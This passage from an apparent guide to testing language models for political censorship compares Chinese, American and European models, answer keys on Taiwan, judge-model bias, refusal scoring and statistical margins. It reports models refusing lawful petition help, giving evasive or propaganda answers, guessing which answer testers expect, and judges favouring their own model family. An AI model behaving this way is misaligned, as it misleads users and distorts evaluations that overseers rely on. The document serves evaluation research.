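This is fairly good evidence that Z.ai's service restricts answers the model itself can give. But it is very weak evidence for Reddy's broader suggestion that Chinese open-weight models don't seem to have censorship in their parameters, because Reddy tested one model and asked each question once by each route.

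A frank answer can still be inaccurate. GLM gave China's rank in the 2025 press freedom index as 172nd of 180 countries, but that was its 2024 rank. China ranked 178th in 2025.

CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) covers research that found censorship and China-friendly narratives in Qwen, a freely available model. According to CBS News, Qwen doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong.

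Two companies have published figures that support this, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). Interpretic AI asked the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, and a judge model classed 98 of the 113 answers on sensitive subjects (87%) as censored. Hirundo used 500 questions of its own and found censorship, bias or propaganda in 47% of the answers from a Qwen model for programmers.

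Both companies publish less restricted versions of Qwen, so they benefit from a high figure for the original. Interpretic AI also doesn't say which model marked the answers or whether anyone checked them. No outside group had repeated either test by 1 November 2026.

Papers on an older, smaller model, Qwen3-8B, also find restrictions in its parameters. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) reports results for eight prompts on each of 15 political subjects. The model refused all eight about Tiananmen and one about Falun Gong, a refusal rate of 7.5%. Its answers to the rest were a mixture of factual, evasive and slanted. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* reports 74% censorship for the same model on a different, deliberately difficult set of questions. Either figure alone would give a very misleading impression of the model.

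Restrictions can also survive when another company retrains the model. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) found that some models Japanese companies had built from Chinese ones still gave answers that were politically correct by Chinese standards. A Japanese company's model would not include Alibaba's service filter, so the restrictions most likely come from the parameters.

| Test | Model | Access | Requests | Result |
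|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy | GLM 5.2 | Z.ai's app | 3, in English | No full answers |
| Reddy | GLM 5.2 | Hosts outside China | The same 3 | 3 full answers |
| Interpretic AI | Qwen3.8-27B | Open weights | 113, in Chinese | 87% judged censored |
| *How Alignment Routes* | Qwen3-8B | Open weights | 120 on 15 subjects | 9 refusals, 8 of them about Tiananmen |

The findings on GLM and Qwen can both be right. Without their developers' filters, GLM gave a full account of 1989 and Qwen3-8B refused every time. Most plausibly, Alibaba trained its model to avoid the subject and Z.ai did so much less or not at all. DeepSeek may use both filtering and training. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes the censorship in DeepSeek-R1 as hard to remove but not permanent.

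Language may account for some of the remaining difference. SpeechMap, a public project that tests models on political subjects, found in 2025 that open-weight Qwen3 models censored criticism of China most thoroughly in Chinese, somewhat less in English and only inconsistently in Finnish. Reddy's questions were in English, so GLM might have done worse in Chinese.

Using OpenRouter doesn't always bypass the developer. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also used it to ask models about Taiwan's sovereignty, and Qwen3 Max returned error code 400 on sensitive prompts. Ablove and colleagues saw the same code when Qwen's app blocked a question at the input stage. Alibaba's filter was probably still active, so readers can't tell whether a result includes a service filter just from knowing that the model was tested through OpenRouter.

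*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* reports that open-weight models also refuse more often when a request concerns China, though this may not settle where the filtering happens. The researchers asked for help with lawful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the cities and the word for the government. The four main Chinese models refused 86% of the English requests set in China and 24% of those set in a foreign democracy. Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but pointed a user in China to official channels.

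The result for open-weight models is much less clear, because the researchers combined the results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Together they refused 36.8% of requests about China and 22.2% of those about foreign democracies, a gap of 14.6 points. Qwen's own gap would be about 29 points if Llama had none, but only about 6 if Llama had the same 23-point gap as the American commercial models in the study. Also, the study measured willingness to help with politics, which is different from willingness to state a fact.

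Organisations that host Chinese models themselves may not know which restrictions come with them. *Le « prompt power » chinois, épisode 2* (Mendès France, 2026) looked at two Chinese models on the French government's AI platform for public bodies. The platform's description of DeepSeek V4 Flash warned that the model might censor some answers. Its description of Qwen3-Coder had no such warning, although Hirundo's figures come from a model of that name.

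### How widely models differed in 2026

The largest recent comparison is Ozerov's, which Vals AI published in October 2026. Ozerov asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China, in five languages, and scored the answers from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China).

Some Chinese models openly criticized China. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and said that the United Nations, journalists and others had documented the violations extensively.

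Chinese and non-Chinese models overlap in the ranking of 25 models. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3.8 Max were the most pro-China, but South Korea's Solar Pro 4 was more pro-China than four Chinese models. One of those four, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro, was also less pro-China than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The larger GLM-5.3 was more pro-China than any American model, so models from the same developer can vary too.

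These scores measure political tilt, not accuracy, so an answer that agrees with an official position counts as pro-China even if that position is factually correct. When Ozerov required yes-or-no answers, the scores changed, sometimes substantially, and models more often reasoned about which answer the tester expected.

Slanted answers were a bigger problem than refusals. DeepSeek's latest model refused often, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and were more likely to endorse the official position. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* found a similar change within the Qwen family, where Qwen3.5 refused none of the sensitive questions but its answers had the highest possible score for slant. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) concludes that Alibaba trained Qwen3 to give positive information about China as well as to refuse. A falling refusal rate is therefore poor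 evidence that a model has become more informative.

Aleph Alpha, a German company, published a harsher assessment in September 2026. It sells "sovereign" AI to governments and businesses, so it has a commercial interest in making Chinese competitors look unreliable. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news article, reports that Aleph Alpha put 967 hand-picked questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Taiwan and internet censorship to six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. An automated marker judged only 17% to 41% of their answers balanced. The rest were refusals, evasions or statements of the official position.

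The percentages of balanced answers don't distinguish refusals from evasive or official answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions. Each Chinese model gave balanced answers to at least 17% of the questions, so about half or more of the answers DeepSeek did give must have been balanced. A model that never refused and reached the top score of 41% would have given evasive or official answers to the other 59%. Its users would get more balanced answers than DeepSeek's users but would also be misled more often.

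*InfoOps Bench* tested a different skill, writing social media posts. One of its control experiments paired factually grounded claims critical of China with harmless political claims. Every Chinese model except GLM 5.2 agreed to write the critical posts 55 to 78 percentage points less often than the harmless ones. GLM 5.2's exception fits with Reddy's result. All the models ran through OpenRouter, so service filters may explain part of the drop for the other Chinese models.

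Restrictions on what models say about China can also distort their answers about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European research institute CEIAS, tested questions about topics like human rights and ethnic minorities elsewhere. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Some answers left out the other country entirely. Aleph Alpha found a milder case in Qwen 3.6, whose answer about censorship in the United States started out fairly balanced but ended by defending China's approach.

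Testers who assume that foreign models know less about China but answer more freely could misjudge how models answer questions about a third country. To test whether a Chinese model is reliable on Hungary, for instance, they should ask about the country's opposition parties and minorities as well as its history and food.

### American and European models by the same standard

American models also treat China as a special case. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, the four American commercial models refused 22.9% of requests set in China, but none set in foreign democracies and almost none set in invented places. Nearly all the refused requests involved organising people, and few involved only expressing an opinion. One possible reason is that organising is riskier for a user in China, but the study doesn't test this.

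The "foreign" requests included some about Washington and Atlanta, which are foreign only to the Chinese models. The American models showed no sign of protecting their own government from petitions or campaigns in those cities. This is a useful check, but it covers only lawful, nonviolent activity.

In Aleph Alpha's test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers to 70% of the questions and France's Mistral Small to 92%. Both did much better than the Chinese models.

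Mistral's model gave the most balanced answers in Aleph Alpha's test, but the company's models did far worse when asked to write posts. The main part of *InfoOps Bench* uses harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources, excluding those that fact-checks found true. Mistral's models repeated the claims or made them more harmful in more than 87% of responses, compared with only 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Mistral's Ministral models made the claims more harmful in over 60% of responses, often by inventing details.

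Many of the models that did well on *InfoOps Bench* were reluctant to write any political posts, including harmless ones, so a low rate of harmful posts isn't always a sign of good judgement. As with Chinese refusals, a user with an accurate claim gets no help.

Ozerov found that most American models, like Chinese ones, gave answers more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, but the difference was much smaller for the American models. In some routine tasks, models, including OpenAI's newest image model, also added official terms that imply Taiwan is part of China.

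American models may pick up a Chinese political slant from training data written by Chinese models. Aleph Alpha found the Chinese Communist Party's line in 17% of answers from Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2 and attributed this to about 3,500 training examples made with DeepSeek and Qwen. Those examples were about 0.04% of the 9.3 million used in that stage of training, so they don't seem to fully explain the result unless they were concentrated on the same subjects as the test questions.

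Some developers outside China set out to change a model's political values. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.8-27B that the company trained further to "reinforce Western values". Testers should check such a model for both old and new distortions, using questions about the United States and Europe as well as China.

The tests by Vals AI and Aleph Alpha concentrate on subjects that are sensitive in China, so they aren't a fair test of American and European models. A fair test would also need a list of subjects on which American and European governments, laws or companies discourage answers. Noels and colleagues came closer by using a worldwide list of political figures.

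## Scoring contested answers and reaching an overall verdict

A worldwide list of sensitive subjects would make a test fairer, but it would also include more questions whose answers governments dispute. The tester has to decide which of these questions have a right answer, where to find it, and how much restricted subjects should count in an overall score.

### Three questions about Taiwan

Testers can sort questions by what evidence would settle them. If independent records agree on the answer, it is a settled fact. If a government rejects the answer, or governments give conflicting answers, it is a disputed fact, and the tester has to check whether documents or witnesses can settle the dispute. If no evidence could settle the question, it asks for an opinion.

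Who governs Taiwan is a settled fact. Its elected leaders govern 23.2 million people on the main island and several smaller ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. The People's Republic of China has never governed the island, as Liff (2025) notes in *U.S. Allies and the Taiwan Strait*. Beijing claims Taiwan, but its stated goal of "peaceful reunification" would make little sense if it already governed it. It is therefore wrong to answer that Beijing governs Taiwan, and an answer stating only that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China doesn't address the question.

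Taiwan's legal status is disputed. Beijing says the island belongs to the People's Republic, and Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, says it is a sovereign country. The United States "acknowledges" Beijing's position without taking one of its own on sovereignty. In the European Parliament briefing *Status of Taiwan (ROC) in an era of growing tension*, Jochheim (2026) counts 12 countries that recognise the government in Taipei, none of them in the EU. Lawyers don't agree either. According to an explainer from The Conversation, Taiwan isn't legally a state, although it has its own population, territory and effective government. The U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Talking Points* treats the question as open.

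A tester can't mark a question like that with a one-word answer key. They can require an answer to include the main positions and who holds each, or ask about a part that has a definite answer, such as whether France recognises Taiwan as a state.

What Taiwan's status should be is a matter of opinion, and Taiwan's own parties disagree about it. The Kuomintang is open to eventual unification with a democratic mainland, while Lai's Democratic Progressive Party does not seek unification. Testers shouldn't score an answer to this question for accuracy, but they can still check the facts in it. For example, none of Taiwan's main parties accepts Beijing's claim, so an answer that says they do contains a factual error.

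Mixing these types in one test makes the score hard to interpret. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, by the Taiwanese legislator Ju-Chun Ko, has ten questions, including "Who is the President of Taiwan?" and "Is Taiwan a country?" To pass, an answer must acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty. Read literally, this rule would fail "Taipei" as an answer to the question about the capital. An answer also fails automatically if it contains certain phrases, such as "One China principle", even if it correctly reports Beijing's use of that phrase. The score measures agreement with Taiwan's government more than accuracy, and an official in Beijing could write an equally precise-looking test with the opposite answer key.

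### Writing the answer key

For disputed facts, the best source is often the document that the dispute is about. Beijing says that United Nations Resolution 2758, which gave it China's seat in 1971, settled Taiwan's status. Liff points out that the text doesn't mention Taiwan. A tester can read the resolution and mark a model wrong for saying that it mentions Taiwan, whatever any government says.

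Independent sources also contain mistakes. In 2022 the American news programme *60 Minutes* told more than ten million viewers that US policy since 1979 had been to recognise Taiwan as part of China. In the 1979 communiqué, the United States only "acknowledges" this as the Chinese position. A grader using an answer key based on the broadcast would mark correct answers wrong.

When official and independent accounts differ, the tester should consider what each source could know. A government is the best source for what its own laws say and what it claims, but a poor one for whether its police mistreated someone. For a question about police conduct, the answer key should rely on court records, witnesses or reporters who had access, with at least two sources that didn't copy each other. If those still disagree, the tester can accept a range of answers or narrow the question. For example, the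 tester can ask whether soldiers shot at protesters in the Tiananmen crackdown rather than how many people died.

The wording of a source can also introduce an opinion into the answer key. Jochheim lists the Republic of China, the state whose government moved to Taiwan in 1949, among four "colonial powers" that ruled the island. The Congressional Research Service says the Republic of China took over Taiwan from Japan in 1945. The key should give the 1945 date without calling the Republic of China a colonial power.

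Answers also go out of date. The Conversation's explainer gives the number of countries that recognise Taiwan as 15, three more than Jochheim's count. Both the question and the answer key therefore need a date, since a model may give an answer that was correct when its developer collected the training text.

A translated question may need a different answer key. One of Pan and Xu's questions asks about "Taiwan" in English but about the "Republic of China" in Chinese. A good answer in Chinese could therefore begin with the Republic's founding on the mainland in 1912, while a good answer in English could begin with the island's geography.

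### Judge models and their relatives

The judge model can affect the result even with a good key. Suppose instead that a tester has no key and uses a large OpenAI model to rate answers for "Chinese bias". The judge has no neutral standard, so its ratings will partly measure how much each answer differs from what an American model would write. If a smaller OpenAI model is also tested, it will probably get one of the best ratings because the two had similar training. Adding a French model as a second baseline makes the comparison easier to interpret, but the ratings still come from an American model.

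*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI judges favour answers from their own model family. It used two American families, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and two Chinese ones, Alibaba's Qwen and 01.AI's Yi. Judges from each family compared pairs of answers to 194 general prompts, and no judge marked its own answers.

Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers can be a misleading measure of favouritism, because the answers may differ in quality. The Qwen judge supported Qwen answers 16 points more than other families' answers, while the Yi judge showed no such preference for Yi answers. But the other judges also tended to prefer Qwen's answers, probably because they were better. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges' support for the same answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0%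 support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was also 7.6 points for Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

Familiarity may explain much of this. Judges could more easily predict text from their own model family, and adjusting for predictability cut the estimated effect by 61%. The study compared families rather than countries, so it doesn't show that a Qwen judge favours Chinese models in general. Its prompts also left more to taste than questions with reference answers do.

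Other studies have found a less consistent pattern:

- In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family than the other judges were, while the Gemma and Llama judges were 3.8 and 2.6 points kinder to theirs.
- *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families but Llama and Mistral judges did not.
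- *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test with three judges, found no strong sign of favouritism.

A tester therefore can't correct for favouritism by subtracting a standard amount, and has to measure it for the judges and questions in use.

Two studies have compared American and Chinese judges on political material. One of them, *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), asked models how far they agreed with statements about US–China disputes. Most replies named one of the options, but 1,505 needed a judge to decide which side they took. GPT-4o mini and a Chinese judge agreed on 97.9% of these. This is reassuring, especially since GPT-4o mini was also one of the models tested and the most pro-American of them. But around two-thirds of the 1,505 replies were probably from a single ByteDance model that declined to take a side. It is easy to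 classify such replies, and much harder to judge whether an account of Xinjiang leaves out something important.

Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, gave their judges a more difficult task. They described an invented violation of international law twice, swapping the two countries the second time, and had a judge rate from 0 to 15 how unevenly a model treated the countries. They chose Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the main judge for its skill at legal reasoning and complex comparisons, and they tested no Anthropic models, so it never rated a model from its own family. A Chinese judge, GLM-4.7, rated every model 1.5 to 2.2 points more uneven than Claude did, but ranked the models in nearly the same order. Scores from different judges may therefore not be comparable even when their rankings are similar. Hiding the countries' names made little difference to Claude's ratings.

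Two people also rated 50 of the pairs without seeing the judges' scores. The table shows agreement as a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Who is compared | All 50 pairs | Randomly chosen pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Claude and the people | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM and the people | 0.33 | 0.66 |

The researchers picked the other pairs for disagreement. The judges did far worse on those than on the random pairs, so readers can learn little from a single agreement rate unless they know how the researchers chose the sample.

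The direction of a judge's errors also matters. In Pan and Xu's study, the judge's accuracy marks agreed with people's 83% of the time, which leaves about 25 disagreements in 145 answers. A model's score would be 17 points too low if all of these went against it, but correct if they cancelled out. Testers should publish agreement rates for each model and language, along with the direction of the disagreements.

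Using several judges helps if they come from different countries and, where possible, from model families that aren't being tested. Awuni and colleagues found that changing which families were on the panel altered 18.5% of the results compared with a balanced panel. Judges that compare two answers should also do so in both orders, because reversing the order changed the winner 55.4% of the time in the same study.

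Another option is a purpose-built classifier, such as the one described in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, which distinguishes censored from uncensored Chinese text with 91% accuracy. It could flag answers for a person to read, but it doesn't check whether a date or a name is right.

### Combining ordinary and restricted questions

Suppose model A answers 84.4% of ordinary questions about China correctly and model B answers 76.8%. On restricted subjects, A gets 42% and B gets 92%. If r is the share of restricted questions in the test, the overall scores are:

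A = 84.4 × (1 − r) + 42 × r

B = 76.8 × (1 − r) + 92 × r

The two are equal when 7.6 × (1 − r) = 50 × r, which gives r = 7.6 / 57.6, or 0.132. A is therefore ahead only when restricted subjects make up less than about 13% of the questions.

The example is only illustrative because its figures come from different generations of models. The ordinary scores come from *DeepSeek-V4*, which reports results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 on Chinese SimpleQA, and many of those questions aren't about China. The restricted scores are roughly those of an older DeepSeek model and GPT-4o in Pan and Xu's study. The scoring there is also more lenient, since it counts every reply that was neither a refusal nor completely inaccurate.

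If the published inaccuracy rate left out refusals, DeepSeek's score in that study would be about 50%. With A at 50%, the limit becomes 7.6 / 49.6, or about 15%.

| Share of restricted questions | A, with 42% on them | A, with 50% on them | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82.3 | 82.7 | 77.6 |
| 10% | 80.2 | 81.0 | 78.3 |
| 15% | 78.0 | 79.2 | 79.1 |
| 20% | 75.9 | 77.5 | 79.8 |
| 50% | 63.2 | 67.2 | 84.4 |

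If a tester pooled Chinese SimpleQA with Pan and Xu's questions, only 4.6% of the test would be restricted. A would win by about 5 points only because one team wrote more questions than the other.

The share should instead reflect what people will ask. A travel company whose customers ask about trains and temples might choose A, while a newsroom that covers Chinese politics should choose B. Testers who give an overall score as well as the two separate ones should state the share they used and the share at which the ranking would change.

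### Three ways to count a refusal

The restricted score depends on how the tester treats refusals. The next table applies three methods to Pan and Xu's results for questions in Chinese. A reply counts as right if it was neither a refusal nor completely inaccurate, and the inaccuracy rate is assumed to be a share of all replies.

| Model | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals count as 0 and errors as −1 | Refusals left out |
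|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 84 | 92 |
| ChatGLM | 81 | 72 | 90 |
| Ernie Bot | 50 | 32 | 74 |
| DeepSeek | 41 | 19 | 65 |
| BaiChuan | 31 | 23 | 79 |

BaiChuan comes last with the first method, fourth with the second and third with the last, although its replies are the same each time. (Its lead of 4 points over DeepSeek in the middle column could easily be chance.)

Counting refusals as wrong shows how often a user gets a usable answer. Leaving them out gives the accuracy among attempted answers, which is informative only alongside the refusal rate. Wei and colleagues suggest a method between these two, penalty scoring, which deducts one point for each wrong answer.

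In the combined example, leaving out A's refusals would raise its score on restricted subjects from 42% to about 66%. A would then stay ahead as long as restricted subjects made up less than about 22% of the test.

Researchers who study political opinion also have to choose how to score replies that take no side. Guey and colleagues scored models from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-American) and counted such replies as 0. ByteDance's model took no side in 57.7% of its replies, which kept its average at about −0.7. Without those replies it scored −1.70, compared with −1.19 for DeepSeek, the most pro-China score in the main ranking. Ozerov's interactive chart of pro-China lean lets readers choose whether to count a refusal as neutral, as fully pro-China or not at all.

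In *Poli-Bias*, refusals could improve or worsen a model's score. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B got the best score for even treatment partly because it often refused both versions of a scenario. Qwen3.5-122B had the worst score, 4.96, which improved to 3.56 when Abboud and colleagues left out pairs with a refusal.

### How much could be chance

A test uses only some of the questions a tester could have asked, and another selection would give a somewhat different score. For a score p, written as a fraction, on n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is:

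Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

| Number of questions | Margin for a score near 50% | Margin for a score near 80% | Margin for the gap between two models near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 points | ±14 | ±25 |
| 145 | ±8 | ±7 | ±12 |
| 3,000 | ±1.8 | ±1.4 | ±2.5 |

The margins of error in the last column assume that the two models' errors are unrelated. Models often miss the same questions, and when they do, the true margin of error for the gap between them is smaller than shown.

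Pan and Xu's less sensitive set has 30 questions, which is enough to detect only very large differences. A 7.6-point lead would be weak evidence of a real difference on 145 questions but clear evidence on 3,000. In the combined example, sampling error alone could put the 13% limit anywhere from about 10% to 17%.

Pan and Xu put each of 145 questions to most models 100 times, which makes 14,500 replies per model. Their statistical analysis rightly treats the questions as the sample, because repeating a question doesn't add a new one. BaiChuan's refusal rate was 60 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5's, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Treating every reply as independent would have shrunk the margin of error to about 1 point. Guey and colleagues collected 19,712 replies on only seven topics, so their results are better evidence about those topics than about US–China relations in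 general.

With only ten questions, even a large difference in scores can be due to chance. DeepSeek Chat passed five of Ko's questions in Chinese and one in English, a difference the paper reports as statistically significant. Four questions went from a pass in Chinese to a fail in English, and none went the other way. If language made no difference, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that language affected the score.

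These margins account only for uncertainty from which questions were selected. They don't account for errors in the answer key or a biased judge, and adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't fix either problem.

### A checklist for reading a comparison

1. Are there separate scores for ordinary questions and restricted subjects? If there is only an overall score, what share of the questions were restricted?
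2. Who wrote the answer key, from which sources and on what date?
3. Does any question ask for an opinion, or require the model to agree with one government?
4. Did a model in the test, or one from the same family, write the questions or mark the answers?
5. How often did people agree with the judge, on which sample, and which models did the disagreements favour?
6. How does the score treat refusals, and what was each model's refusal rate?
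7. How many different questions were there, not counting repeats, and is the gap larger than the margin of error?
8. Which version of each model did the testers use, in which language, and through an app, a paid interface or a download?
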